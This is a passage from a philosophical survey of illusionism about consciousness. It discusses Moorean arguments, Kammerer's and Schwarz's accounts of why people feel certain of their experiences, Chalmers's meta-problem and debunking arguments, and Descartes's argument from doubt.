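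Weak illusionists, who say only that phenomenal character is not quite what it seems, claim much less. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, thinks some version of weak illusionism is almost certainly true, because vision seems more detailed than it is. But he argues that weak illusionists have not removed what he calls the hard problem, which is to explain why brain processes come with any feeling at all. Showing that pain only seems non-physical would not explain why it hurts. To remove the problem, an illusionist has to deny that there is anything it is like to be in pain, and only this strong version threatens the belief that one is having an experience.

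Although Frankish gave illusionism its name in 2016, the idea is older. Kammerer mentions an almost forgotten 1941 article by the Danish philosopher Alf Ross, and Jay Garfield finds a similar view in the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, who wrote long before modern science. Frankish uses this to answer the charge that only worship of science could make someone deny phenomenal character.

### Moore's hands

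In 1939, the English philosopher G. E. Moore offered to prove that there is an external world by holding up his two hands. He thought he knew that he had hands, and that if there are hands, there are external objects. Chalmers models an argument against strong illusionism on Moore's:

1. At least some of the time, people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. Strong illusionism is therefore false.

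Chalmers thinks the first premise is obvious. He says the second is true because feeling pain is having an experience, and almost by definition there is something it is like to have an experience.

Some opponents reject the second premise. Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, holds that the appearance of phenomenal properties is an illusion, but that people are not mistaken when they judge that they sometimes feel pain. Chalmers advises strong illusionists to reject the first premise instead. They can say that people feel pain in a sense that involves only the brain registering damage and trying to stop it. But he thinks this isn't the sense in which people obviously feel pain, so illusionists should admit that they are denying something that seems undeniable.

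An illusionist will complain that this begs the question, since she denies the first premise. Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, reports Stoljar's answer that Moore knew he had hands by looking at them, without first refuting the sceptic. The woman with the toothache likewise knows by introspection that she is in pain, without first refuting illusionism. This is a good answer to the charge of circular reasoning, because an argument can fail to persuade an opponent and still give a person who knows its premises a good reason to accept its conclusion.

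But the illusionist can say that her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain, so their finding it obvious does not count against her. Chalmers replies that his evidence is the pain itself, not his finding it obvious. If he has the pain, that is excellent evidence, but the illusionist thinks he has only the conviction that he is in pain. Chalmers admits that the illusionist's side of this exchange is the more interesting, though he still thinks illusionism is false.

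Loginov thinks the second premise is the weak one. Moore relied on the idea that things like hands can exist when no one perceives them. Anyone who has left a kettle on the stove and gone to another room accepts this. Loginov doubts that common sense includes anything comparable about pain. If a doctor asks what a pain feels like, the patient may say that it is like something pricking her from the inside, and an illusionist can accept that answer as a description of how her body is affecting her. Philosophers who want to say more usually resort to "it feels like *this*" or to the phrase "what it is like", which Loginov says even philosophy students take time to learn to use.

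He also argues that Chalmers cannot make the premise true by definition, because Chalmers accepts that illusionism is coherent. This does not follow, because someone who says nobody feels pain does not contradict any definition of feeling pain, just as someone who says there are no unicorns accepts that unicorns have horns. Loginov's point about ordinary language is better, though it may show only that people seldom need a word for something they take for granted.

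### Would an illusion of pain hurt?

A quicker reply to illusionism is that the view makes no sense. A mirage doesn't quench a traveller's thirst, but an illusion of pain would presumably hurt, and anything that hurts is a pain. This reply relies on the no-gap thesis, which Beghetto finds in Giovanni Merlo's argument that people cannot be wrong in believing that their experiences have phenomenal character. Merlo's argument draws on Kripke's remark about pain.

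Frankish replies that the objection assumes that every illusion consists of feelings. On his view, someone under the illusion that she has a pain with phenomenal character is just reacting as she would if she had one, which includes firmly believing that she has one. No further feeling of pain is needed to produce the belief. Chalmers, who rejects illusionism, agrees that it is coherent on this point. He gives the example of people who think they see their whole surroundings in detail. Their illusion is a false judgement, and they need not have a second, fully detailed experience that misleads them.

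Beghetto applies this reply to the two readings of the no-gap thesis. A strong illusionist can accept the felt reading, on which an experience that feels painful is painful. She will say that this is true of phenomenal character but that, as with unicorns, no examples exist. The believed reading implies that people's judgements about their own experience are never wrong, which illusionists and many realists deny. Neither reading refutes illusionism, because the felt reading would do so only if we already knew that there are feelings, and the believed reading only if we assumed that judgements about them cannot be false.

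Descartes's cogito does not show that anyone can be certain of having phenomenal experience either. Hamilton thought that a doubt about consciousness could exist only in consciousness, and a reader of Schwitzgebel's blog raised the same objection to illusionism. Kammerer replied in the comments that people can doubt and know things without phenomenal consciousness. A person who doubts is certainly thinking, and Descartes's demon cannot deceive her about that, but it does not follow that her thinking has any phenomenal character.

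Illusionists can even offer a kind of infallibility. Frankish imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the fire alarm is going off. The recording cannot be wrong, because playing it is part of the alarm's going off. Similarly, when someone sincerely says that a dress seems yellow, her statement is part of the reaction she reports. But that reaction normally includes associations and emotions too. A damaged brain might produce the sincere words without them, and it is unclear whether the dress would then seem yellow to her in Frankish's sense. This infallibility also falls short of the guarantee realists wanted about how she feels, because it covers only how she reacts.

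Frankish's reply shows that illusionism is consistent, but it gives no reason to think it true. He asks readers to imagine all the effects that their experiences would have, and then to imagine those effects occurring without the experiences. Most realists can do this, since it is how they imagine a zombie, but they find it harder to believe that what they are imagining is their own situation.

### Is it obvious that it is obvious?

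Realists may still say that the existence of pain is so obvious that no argument could overturn it. Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that they cannot show this without begging the question. His argument, as Loginov and Schwitzgebel set it out, starts from the limits of Moore's method of rejecting a theory because it conflicts with something obvious. The method is reasonable against a purely philosophical theory, such as scepticism about whether our hands exist. But it also seems obvious that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, and nobody should reject Einstein's theory of relativity because it implies otherwise. Illusionists say that their arguments are partly scientific. They argue that phenomenal character would be unlike anything else in nature, and that a brain might produce the belief in it whether or not it existed.

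So the premise that people feel pain needs better support than the premise that Moore has hands. Kammerer calls this super-Moorean certainty. Someone has it if she can conclusively rule out the opposite view, despite strong scientific and metaphysical arguments for it, without relying on any disputed philosophical theory.

Kammerer then asks whether people have this certainty about their pains. Illusionists have much the same reasons to doubt this as to doubt phenomenal character. A link between a person and her pain that made her belief immune to all contrary evidence would be just as strange in nature, and people might believe in the link whether or not it existed. If the realist replies that it is super-obvious that she has such certainty, the illusionist will raise the same doubts about that claim, and the realist will have to say that it is super-obvious that it is super-obvious. Kammerer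 thinks that she must stop giving this reply at some level, because people have no commonsense opinion about whether something is obvious ten levels up. She can then appeal only to a philosophical theory, such as a theory of acquaintance, but these theories are disputed and may already imply that illusionism is false.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares Kammerer's argument with one Hume made about arithmetic. Hume observed that merchants make mistakes in long sums, so they must sometimes make mistakes in the simple additions that make them up. He concluded that people should be slightly unsure that 7 plus 5 is 12, slightly unsure how unsure to be, and so on without end, until they have no confidence left. An argument that leaves nobody with any reason to believe that 7 plus 5 is 12 proves too much, and Schwitzgebel thinks that Kammerer's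 fails for similar reasons.

He suggests three ways to resist. A person can refuse to go on doubting after a level or two unless she has a particular reason to. She can also accept every doubt but let each one lower her confidence by less than the one before. If she starts at 100 per cent and loses 5 points to the first doubt, 2.5 to the second, 1.25 to the third and so on, she never drops below 90. Or she may find that some later doubts are doubts about earlier ones, and so raise her confidence again.

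Kammerer replied in the comments that illusionists, unlike Hume, have a positive reason for doubt at every level, and that these reasons all push in the same direction, so the doubts do not stop or reverse. He added that the obviousness cannot settle at some high value, because people have no intuitions beyond a certain level. Schwitzgebel answered that if whatever is obvious is also obviously obvious, then someone who finds pain obvious has all the levels at once. She does not need a separate thought for each, just as a rock does not need a separate part for each of the other rocks it is disposed to attract. Kammerer objected that this principle is itself a disputed philosophical claim. Schwitzgebel held that the principle only has to be true, and that the realist does not have to show it is obvious.

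Schwitzgebel is right that people can know things without being able to defend their knowledge at every level, since otherwise they would know nothing. But Kammerer is right that his doubts differ from Hume's. Suppose someone learns that a drug in her coffee makes false sums look obvious. She should trust her arithmetic less until it wears off, even if all her sums that day are correct. How much less depends on how good her evidence about the drug is. Similarly, the force of Kammerer's argument depends on how good the arguments for illusionism are. Loginov doubts that they are anywhere near as good as Einstein's, whose theory made precise predictions that others later confirmed.

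The Moorean argument may well survive, but as an argument from something very obvious rather than something certain. Schwitzgebel says he is no fan of absolute certainty about anything, and two of his three replies allow the realist's confidence to be below 100 per cent. Such confidence is enough to reject illusionism, though it is less than Descartes wanted.

### Introspection that cannot go wrong

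A realist who wants more needs an account of how people are aware of their experiences. Anna Giustina offers one that develops her work with Kriegel on thing-introspection. Beghetto describes it and asks whether it rules out illusionism. Giustina starts from the fact that people acquire phenomenal concepts by having experiences. Someone who tastes papaya for the first time has no concept of that taste. If they could introspect the taste only by applying that concept, they could never introspect it, and so could never acquire the concept. Giustina concludes that there must be a form of introspection that uses no concepts, which she calls primitive introspection.

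Primitive introspection uses no concepts, so it is free of error if all introspective errors come from misapplying concepts. Giustina also holds that it is direct, with no judgement or causal process between a person and the experience she is aware of. Illusionists think introspection is something like a sense that detects brain states and misrepresents them. If Giustina is right, primitive introspection involves no process in which that misrepresentation could occur.

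Illusionists answer that there is no primitive introspection, and that people are merely disposed to judge that they have it. They can also explain concepts of experience differently. Kammerer thinks humans have a built-in concept of experience, which they apply automatically to some of their own states. Frankish thinks people form concepts such as that of the taste of papaya from the illusion, so these concepts seem informative but do not apply to anything.

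Beghetto adds a dilemma about what it means to call primitive introspection "infallible". If it never errs in the actual world but could in principle, then the experience and the awareness of it must be distinct, because otherwise no error would be possible. One could then occur without the other, so the no-gap thesis is false and illusionism is a real possibility. If errors are impossible even in principle, she argues, then there is no such thing as getting it right either, because a rule that nobody could break is not a rule. Primitive introspection would then give people no knowledge.

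Giustina can accept that errors are impossible in principle, because Beghetto's argument against this option is weak. Nobody can falsely believe that she exists, but people can still truly believe it. Beghetto thinks that if there were no wrong way for the taste of papaya to appear in introspection, there would be nothing to learn by tasting one. But a person who has eaten only tomatoes has made no introspective mistake about papaya. She doesn't know its taste because she has never experienced it, and she can learn it by tasting one.

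Amber Ross argues, and Frankish agrees, that real things do not depend on what people believe about them, so if nobody could be wrong about phenomenal character, it is more like something in a story than something real. This would be a serious objection to Giustina and Kriegel, who compared introspecting with inventing a character in a novel, but some real things do depend on what people think. A banknote's value is real, for example, but it would disappear if everyone stopped treating the note as money.

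The simpler illusionist reply is more damaging. Giustina's theory implies that if the woman is aware of an ache in this direct way, then there is an ache. The illusionist accepts this but denies that she has any such awareness. To be certain of the ache, she would have to be certain that she is aware of it in this way, and someone with only the disposition to judge would also say she was directly aware of an ache.

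Gertler's thought about the evil genius now looks less decisive. She suspected him of causing her pinching sensation, which gave her no reason to doubt that she had it. An illusionist suspects that he caused only her judgement that she feels a pinch, and no sensation at all. If Gertler does feel the pinch, she has the pinch itself to go on, which the genius's victim lacks, and she may well know that she feels it. But she has no independent way to check whether she is that victim, and because this scenario is at least consistent, it is hard to say that no possible scenario could undermine her belief.

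### Realists who are not certain

Some of the firmest opponents of illusionism accept that they might be wrong. The British philosopher Philip Goff has said that all there is to a feeling is how it feels, and that "when you feel it, you know how it feels" (quoted in Shabasson 2024, *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*). Yet in *Is Consciousness an Illusion?* he puts his confidence that illusionism is false at 95 per cent. He says that the existence of what illusionists deny is not certain, but that it seems more evident than the reality of the external world. In his view, it could be an illusion only in the way that he could be living in a simulation, or that 2 plus 2 could equal 5.

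The two statements are compatible. If Goff has a feeling, he knows how it feels, but he can still be less than certain that he has feelings. The 95 per cent is harder to reconcile with the comparison. If the existence of feelings is more evident than that of the external world, and he is only 95 per cent sure that feelings exist, he should presumably be less than 95 per cent sure that he has a desk. Perhaps he means that arguments for illusionism have slightly lowered his confidence in feelings, while nobody has given him a comparable argument that desks don't exist.

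Chalmers finds it obvious that people feel pain, but he takes illusionism seriously. He has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist, and he has more sympathy with illusionism than with most materialist views. Schwitzgebel doubts most of what people say about their experience. He is less sure that anyone can doubt having any experience at all, though he adds that maybe they can. None of these philosophers needs certainty to reject illusionism, because a person can rule out a theory for being much less likely than what it denies. People rule out most bad theories this way.

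### Facts and words

Part of the disagreement is about words. Chalmers describes three illusionist views that agree about everything in the brain. On all three, introspection represents people as having certain simple properties that nothing has. Some brain states do the representing, and others are the states represented. On the first view, "phenomenal consciousness" names the missing properties, so it does not exist. On the other two, it names one or the other set of brain states, so it exists but is not what it seems. Chalmers says that this is, at one level, only a choice of words, but he thinks the name belongs to whatever people's introspective concepts purport to pick out, which favours the first view.

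Physicalist realists are close to the third group. They hold that the woman's concept of her ache picks out a brain state, and an illusionist may agree with them about every event in her brain. The two disagree about what her concept requires, and so about whether the brain state satisfies it. Dualists also disagree with illusionists about what exists, because they think the ache is something over and above the brain state.

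Schwitzgebel tries to define experience in a way everyone could accept. He points to clear cases, such as pains, sights and mental images, and says that experience is the obvious thing they have in common. He calls this definition innocent because it does not require that experience be immaterial or that people know it infallibly. Kammerer thinks the definition can mean two things. If experience is whatever important feature these cases share, then it probably exists, and he does not object to it. If it has to be the feature that seems obvious to introspection, then the definition includes introspection's mistakes, and he denies that such a feature exists. Schwitzgebel finds the first reading too weak, because the shared feature might be an electrical rhythm in the brain that nobody would recognise as experience.

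It remains a factual question about human psychology whether someone attending to a toothache just notices it or already takes it to be something that no brain state could be. Kammerer thinks this mistake is built into introspection, while Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers add it afterwards. If Schwitzgebel is right, illusionists have refuted a theory of pain without casting doubt on pain itself.

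The belief that seemed safest from the demon was the woman's thought that it is like this to be her. In Chalmers's dialogue, the illusionist answers that if "this" refers to how being her seems, then being her is nothing like this. If it refers to how being her actually is, then the thought is true, but being her is unlike how it seems. Chalmers would say that the ache itself gives "this" its meaning, so the thought cannot be false. The illusionist replies that there was no ache to give the word its meaning, and the woman has only the ache to show that he is wrong.

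## Why would a brain be so sure of its own experience?

Strong illusionists say that the woman with the toothache has no ache of the kind she believes in, so they need to explain why she is so sure of it. Realists need to explain her certainty too. When she tells the dentist that it hurts, her lips and tongue move. If events in her brain cause those movements, someone could explain her words by tracing those causes, without first settling whether the ache is physical, non-physical or an illusion.

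Chalmers calls the general form of this task the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem about why brain processes come with any feeling. They say, for instance, that no account of the brain would explain pain, or that one person's red might look like another's green. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, he asks for an explanation in topic-neutral terms, meaning terms that do not mention experience or anything equivalent to it. "She says it hurts because it does" may be true, but it leaves the hurting unexplained. The explanation can refer to neurons, computations, evolutionary history and the way a system represents its own states.

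Nobody knows how many people make these judgements. Chalmers cites a 2018 study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo in which participants thought that phenomena tied to subjective experience were relatively hard for science to explain. In a commentary on Chalmers, Irvine adds that people with such an intuition may not take it seriously in their reasoning.

One simple answer is that introspection does not show people their brains at work, so their experiences seem not to be brain processes. Armstrong compared this to a stage illusion in which a sheet hides a woman's head and the audience sees a headless woman. Chalmers objects that people often can't see someone's head, yet don't conclude that she is headless. They also introspect their beliefs without noticing any neurons, yet few find it baffling that a brain could believe that Canberra is in Australia. He suggests that experience differs from belief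 because people have a sense of acquaintance with it. An ache seems to be directly present, and feeling it seems to reveal its whole nature. He thinks the impression of direct presence matters most for explaining why people are certain that they have experiences.

### Learning from a signal

Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, looks for the source of this certainty in the way a well-designed creature would learn from its senses. He assumes that the creature has a probability for every claim it has a view on, and that it updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. When it learns some claim E, its new probability for any claim A is its old probability for A on the assumption that E is true:

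P_new(A) = P_old(A and E) ÷ P_old(E)

If A is E itself, the answer is 1, so the creature has to become certain of whatever it learns. But perception doesn't seem to make us certain of anything in the world. Someone who looks out of the window sees rain running down the street, but a film crew could be making the rain, and the liquid could be vodka. If she had taken those possibilities seriously beforehand, looking would not have ruled them out.

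In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating beliefs without becoming certain of anything. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the wall in front of it is red, and a glance in poor light raises this to 0.69. It also thinks the chance that it is in the nursery is 0.5 if the wall is red and 0.1 if it is not. Jeffrey's rule weights these two figures by the new probabilities for the wall. The chance that the robot is in the nursery becomes 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.38, up from 0.18 before the glance.

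Jeffrey's rule does not explain why the glance should raise the probability to 0.69 rather than 0.5 or 0.9. Rudolf Carnap had given up a similar idea for the same reason, and he pointed out the problem to Jeffrey in 1957. Schwarz thinks nobody has found a plausible answer since. Assigning a fixed figure to each kind of glance would not work. If the robot knows that a red lamp is shining on the wall, the same glance should hardly change the probability. A second look from the same spot in the same light should also count for less than the first.

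Schwarz's solution resembles a standard method in artificial intelligence, which is to give the robot probabilities for its own sensory signals. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the wall is red. It expects its light sensors to send a signal S with probability 0.9 if the wall is red and 0.1 if it is not. Before it looks, the probability that the wall is red and S arrives is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and the probability that the wall is not red and S arrives is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. When S arrives, the probability of S goes to 1, and the probability that the wall is red goes to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.69. The robot has updated its belief about the wall as Jeffrey recommended, but the new figure now follows from the robot's earlier probabilities.

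The robot also gets the difficult cases right. If it knows about the red lamp, it expects S with probability 0.9 whatever the colour of the wall, so the chance that the wall is red stays at 0.2. If it instead takes a second, identical look, its confidence that the wall is red stays at 0.69, because a sensible robot expects the same signal again from the same spot. If it treated the second look as fresh evidence, it would become about 95 per cent sure. In every case the robot becomes certain only of S.

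### What the robot is certain of

S is a burst of electrical activity in the robot's visual system, but the robot doesn't need information about electrochemistry to look for mushrooms. Schwarz points out that the method works just as well if each kind of burst activates a bare tag, such as "A" or "B", in the robot's database. Engineers could then replace the sensors with ones that produce a different kind of signal, connect them to the same tags, and perhaps leave the rest of the database unchanged.

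Schwarz calls claims about the surroundings real propositions and the tags imaginary ones, by analogy with real and imaginary numbers. An imaginary proposition does not describe a way the world could be. Its probabilities represent how the robot would change its other beliefs if a particular signal arrived, and Schwarz sees no need to count it as true or false. He finds it unsurprising that such propositions never turn out to be false.

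This kind of certainty would have disappointed Descartes. The demon can't deceive the robot about the tag, but only because the tag makes no claim that could be false. The robot might still take the tag for a claim about the world, because its database need not distinguish the two. It may seem to the robot that perception reveals an extra dimension of reality with certainty, while everything else remains only probable.

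Schwarz thinks people may be in a similar position. He asks readers to recall or imagine an ordinary day's skiing, with snow ahead and icy wind in their faces, and to say how likely it is that they are on that slope now. The probability seems to be zero, not just very low. Philosophers who invent sceptical scenarios seem to agree, since they nearly always leave the victim's experience as it is and change everything else. Yet if an experience is a brain state, it is odd that merely having one should let people rule out being in other brain states, since learning about brain states normally takes scientific study. On Schwarz's model, people rule out being on the slope because the tag of the skiing experience conflicts with the tag of their present one, which requires no knowledge of the brain.

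The model deals with Mary in the same way. A robot could know that red things put its circuits into state X without knowing which tag goes with X, because the tags have no logical connection with claims about circuits. When it first saw something red, it would become certain of a tag but could not tell from this that it was in state X. If it thought about this, it might conclude that physics leaves something out, even though it was a physical machine in a physical world. The model also suggests why beliefs seem less puzzling than pains. Tags are for incoming signals, and a belief, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, is not an incoming signal.

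In a 2019 article, Schwarz gives evolutionary reasons for such a design. An animal that left a snake-like stick in the grass should react differently to a snake-like shape there than an animal that did not, though both receive the same stimulus. Their brains therefore need a way to record the stimulus without concluding that there is a snake. Brains also have to compress what the senses deliver. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, could produce ten to the power of a million patterns. Schwarz suggests that brains reuse the compressed features to represent objects, so that surfaces seem to have colours that nobody could define in physical terms.

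If Schwarz is right, it is unclear whether a woman who says she is in pain is saying anything true. He imagines physical creatures who come to say a certain sentence whenever a burn switches on a certain tag, and he thinks "I am feeling pain" works in roughly this way. If pressed, he would call the sentence true, since the speakers are following the rules of their language. But he allows that in a strict sense it may be neither true nor false, because it does not represent the world as being any particular way, and in that sense the woman can be neither right nor wrong about her pain.

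Schwarz presents this account as an idealisation. Exact updating by Bayes's rule would take far too much computation for a real brain, so at best people work somewhat like his robot. He also accepts that experience does not depend only on the stimulation of the senses. When each eye is shown a different picture, for example, people tend to see first one and then the other, though the stimulation stays the same. He speculates that consciousness may depend on a later stage, when the brain has settled on a single guess about the surroundings.

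### Inferred feelings and a fire alarm

In *Bayesing qualia* (2019), the philosophers Andy Clark and Sam Wilkinson and the neuroscientist Karl Friston build on Schwarz's idea. They describe the brain as a hierarchy of inferences, and the qualities people find in their experience as conclusions of those inferences, not raw data. These conclusions lie at a middle level, between the stimulation of the senses and beliefs about objects. The brain treats them as especially certain but can also recognise that they do not settle how things are in the world, so a person may be sure that something looks red and unsure whether it is red. Clark and colleagues think that advanced creatures then come to regard these appearances as a special kind of thing, and become puzzled about them.

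They suppose that the brain gives some inference a very high probability, and that the person reports this as certainty. They stop short of Schwarz's full certainty because a brain that gave an inference a probability of exactly 1 could not revise it as more information arrived.

Frankish explains why people's reports of their own experience carry authority without assuming that the brain has any special certainty. Someone who tastes an unfamiliar fruit is well placed to describe how it affects her, and she can warn others that it is bitter. Frankish thinks brains monitor their own reactions partly because such reports are useful. A rough summary is enough for this purpose, so the brain's model of its reactions leaves out nearly all the detail. What remains seems to be a simple quality, immediately present and impossible to put into words.

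Frankish's fire alarm, whose recorded message cannot be false, shows that a report can make itself true in an ordinary, physical way. But the alarm is not sure of anything, so a guarantee of truth is not the same as certainty. To explain why the woman is so sure that she feels an ache, Frankish has to rely on the other part of his account, the simplified model of her own reactions.

Explanations like these would be more convincing if someone could build a system that worked as they describe. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes an early attempt. Buck Shlegeris wrote the agent for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was investigating which beings matter morally. The project was meant to partly answer critics who complain that illusionists and functionalists (who identify experience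 with what mental states do) leave out the details of how people come to judge as they do.

The agent uses a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from given assumptions. Muehlhauser credits the agent's principles to Chalmers and Kammerer. In a sample run that Shlegeris published with the code, the agent answers that 2 plus 2 is 4. When asked whether two agents called Bob and Jane have the same qualia (felt qualities) for every colour, it answers, "Both that statement and its negation are possible." Many philosophers would say the same about two human beings.

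Chalmers regards Shlegeris's program as a very simple system with obvious limitations, but he thinks that better ones could test proposed solutions to the meta-problem. He also sees it as a warning about the suggestion, made by some philosophers, that a machine's puzzlement about consciousness is a reason to think it conscious. Most people would deny that the program is conscious, though some of its answers resemble those of a puzzled human. The program does not show that human judgements arise in the same way, because its designers chose its principles with those judgements in mind. Its answer about Bob and Jane also does not involve any certainty about an experience of its own.

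### Is anyone that sure?

In *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, Kammerer (2021) groups Schwarz's proposal with that of Clark and colleagues as "designed certainty views", because both trace the certainty to the way the mind is built. He likes this feature because if the sense of acquaintance were a mistake in reasoning, careful people should be able to get rid of it, and they can't. But he has two objections to these views.

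First, people are not fully certain of their experiences. The recruit with the icicle at his throat, once he learns what it is, would probably admit he was wrong to think he was in pain. People who think they see colour and detail out to the edges of their vision can soon learn otherwise. And some philosophers are strong illusionists, which should be impossible if everyone gave the existence of their own experience a probability of 1.

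Clark and colleagues can allow for these doubts, because they suppose that the brain is only nearly certain. But Kammerer objects that near-certainty doesn't set experience apart. He is just as sure that his name is François and that he is not the Queen of the United Kingdom, and neither fact strikes him as directly present in the way a pain is. It doesn't help to say that the brain is nearly certain while the person is fully certain, because a person who becomes an illusionist is not fully certain.

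Kammerer's second objection is that full certainty would still not explain the sense of acquaintance, the impression of having especially good access to something. People are fully certain that 1 plus 1 is 2, but numbers don't seem present to them as a toothache does. He also imagines waking up with an unshakable conviction that there is intelligent life on Mars, perhaps because of a tiny stroke in the night. He would bet his life on it, but he would have no impression of being in touch with any Martians, and would wonder how he knew.

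Some psychiatric patients seem to be in almost this position. People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One patient told an interviewer that he could understand why nobody believed him, and that he would find the story very hard to believe himself. A patient with the Cotard delusion, who was convinced that she was dead, said she did not know how she had died and suggested flu. Neither claimed any special access to the supposed fact. Kammerer admits that these patients may not be fully certain, or that whatever normally links certainty to a sense of acquaintance may have broken down.

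In a January 2023 blog post, *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, Schwarz answers that the recruit misclassified his sensation, much as someone who knows what gnocchi are may wrongly count them as pasta. Someone who sees fourteen pens on a desk and takes them for fifteen has failed to work out the number from her experience. To be uncertain of the experience itself, she would have to be unable to rule out having a very different one, such as that of skiing. Schwarz concedes that people may not be able to rule out feeling very slightly warmer than they do. His model also doesn't cover patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, since one hemisphere may be unaware of an experience in the other.

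Schwarz says that illusionists deny that anything fits a certain theoretical description. His model implies only that perception makes people certain of something, even if they have no words or concepts for it. So illusionists can be as certain of their tags as anyone else is of theirs. Kammerer replied in the comments that illusionists can deny the thing people point to when they introspect, without using any theoretical description. He also doubts that anyone can think about experience without relying on a theory of it.

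Schwarz accepted that certainty does not always bring a sense of acquaintance. He thought the sense depends on how the certainty arises. A signal makes the creature certain of something it was uncertain of a moment before, with no reasoning in between, so the fact seems to be revealed to it directly. Kammerer answered that if this directness explains the sense of acquaintance, high confidence would produce it too, and certainty is unnecessary. Schwarz still thought that full certainty helps, since the thing people feel acquainted with seems to be fully revealed.

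This is a fair description of the impression, but Kammerer's point about the directness still stands, and Schwarz's defence of full certainty protects only the tag. The woman's belief that she is in pain also applies a concept, and the recruit went wrong in applying one. The part that remains certain is very similar to the thought "it is like this", which survived the objections to infallibility because it didn't classify the experience.

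Kammerer thinks people introspect through a theory of mind that is innate, works below the level of awareness, and cannot be switched off. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, he proposes that one principle of this theory is that an inner state makes something appear to its owner if and only if it resembles that thing as closely as an inner state can. The inner state that most closely resembles an experience of pain is an experience of pain. So anyone who relies on the principle will find it obvious that pain cannot appear to her unless she has it (the no-gap thesis) and that it appears to her whenever she has it (self-intimation). One assumption thus accounts for both impressions. Whether people have such a theory is a question for psychology, and the answer would also show whether Kammerer or Schwarz is nearer the truth about where the impression of certainty comes from.

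### Would she believe it anyway?

Suppose that one of these explanations is right. It describes how the woman's judgement that she is in pain came about, and it does so without mentioning pain. Philosophers use similar discoveries to undermine other beliefs. If evolution or culture would have made people believe in gods whether or not there were any, the fact that people believe in gods is no evidence for them. Chalmers sets out the parallel argument about experience, called a debunking argument, as follows:

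1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

If the argument works, the woman's certainty, however strong, is no evidence that she has an ache. She might still have one, but she would have no good reason to believe so, and illusionism would then be the natural conclusion.

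Physicalist realists can say that the explanation is not independent of the ache. On their view, the ache is a brain process, and if that process causes her judgement, an explanation in terms of neurons includes the ache under another name. The argument threatens people more if they think, as Chalmers does, that experience is something over and above the brain process. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* holds that orthodox physicalism already gives a natural account of why people find consciousness puzzling.

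Chalmers gives three replies. The first is that a phenomenal belief can contain the experience it is about, so an account of the brain might explain the woman's words and her inclination to say them but leave out part of her belief. The second is that her acquaintance with the ache justifies her belief, and this doesn't require the ache to cause anything. These two replies are consistent, but they depend on theories of concepts and acquaintance that illusionists reject, so they will reassure only people who already accept those theories.

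His third reply is stronger because it does not depend on any special view of experience. An explanation may be called "independent" of something if it does not mention that thing, or if the events it describes could have occurred without it. In both senses, we can explain people's beliefs about tables independently of tables, by describing only their brains. Nobody concludes that these beliefs are unjustified, and they are justified because tables cause them. So the second premise is plausible only if consciousness neither causes our beliefs about it nor forms any part of what explains them, and a solution to the meta-problem would not show that.

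Chalmers admits that he still finds the situation uncomfortable, and he offers illusionists an argument that avoids his first two replies. It is about people's inclinations to judge rather than their beliefs, and about coincidence rather than justification. If everything people are inclined to say about consciousness can be explained independently of consciousness, then they could be right only by coincidence. That would be very strange, so they are probably wrong.

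This also constrains scientific theories of consciousness. A realist should expect that whatever gives rise to experience also helps to produce judgements about it. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how thoroughly a system integrates information. But the theory also implies that a computer simulation of a highly integrated system could behave the same way and give the same reports while integrating no information at all. Integration then seems inessential to explaining the reports, which Chalmers counts as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt the theory.

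The way out that most attracts Chalmers is that experience causes our judgements about it. A computational description of the brain explains behaviour without mentioning neurons, though neurons carry out the computations. Perhaps experience, in turn, carries out the processes that produce those judgements. The woman's pain would then cause her to say that it hurts, even though a correct explanation of her words could leave the pain out. But it still seems lucky that experience plays this role, when something else could have produced the same words. On Hedda Hassel Mørch's view, this is not luck, because some causal powers are by nature experiences and nothing else could play their role. Chalmers thinks such a view might remove the coincidence, but he warns that it is far from straightforward to see how experience could play precisely the role required.

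## Does being certain of the mind and not of the body show that they differ?

Whatever explains a person's certainty about her own mind, she is not equally certain about her body. Descartes's demon could make her seem to see her hands and feel a toothache even if she had neither hands nor teeth, but he could not make her believe falsely that she exists. This difference may seem to show that her mind and body are distinct.

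Descartes seems to reason this way in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He found that he could pretend he had no body, but not that he did not exist, and he concluded that he was a thinking thing entirely distinct from his body. In the introduction to his translation of the *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Michael Moriarty reports that Descartes later told a correspondent he had decided to include this part of the *Discourse* only at the last minute, and had not explained some of its principles well enough.

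Philosophers call this the argument from doubt, and they usually set it out like this:

1. I cannot doubt that my mind exists.
2. I can doubt that my body exists.
3. If my mind were my body, whatever was true of one would be true of the other.
4. So my mind is not my body.

The third line applies Leibniz's law, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Cartesian Dualism* gives as the principle behind the argument. Under this law, if one thing is identical to another, they have all their properties in common. The law is hard to fault. For example, if the burglar is left-handed and the butler is not, the butler is not the burglar.

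### The man in the mask

Suppose a woman at a magic show sees a masked man. She wonders whether anyone is really there, because the magician may be using mirrors, but she is certain that her father exists. By the reasoning of the argument from doubt, she could conclude that the masked man is not her father. But her father may have slipped out of his seat and put on the mask, and then he would be the masked man despite her doubts about him.

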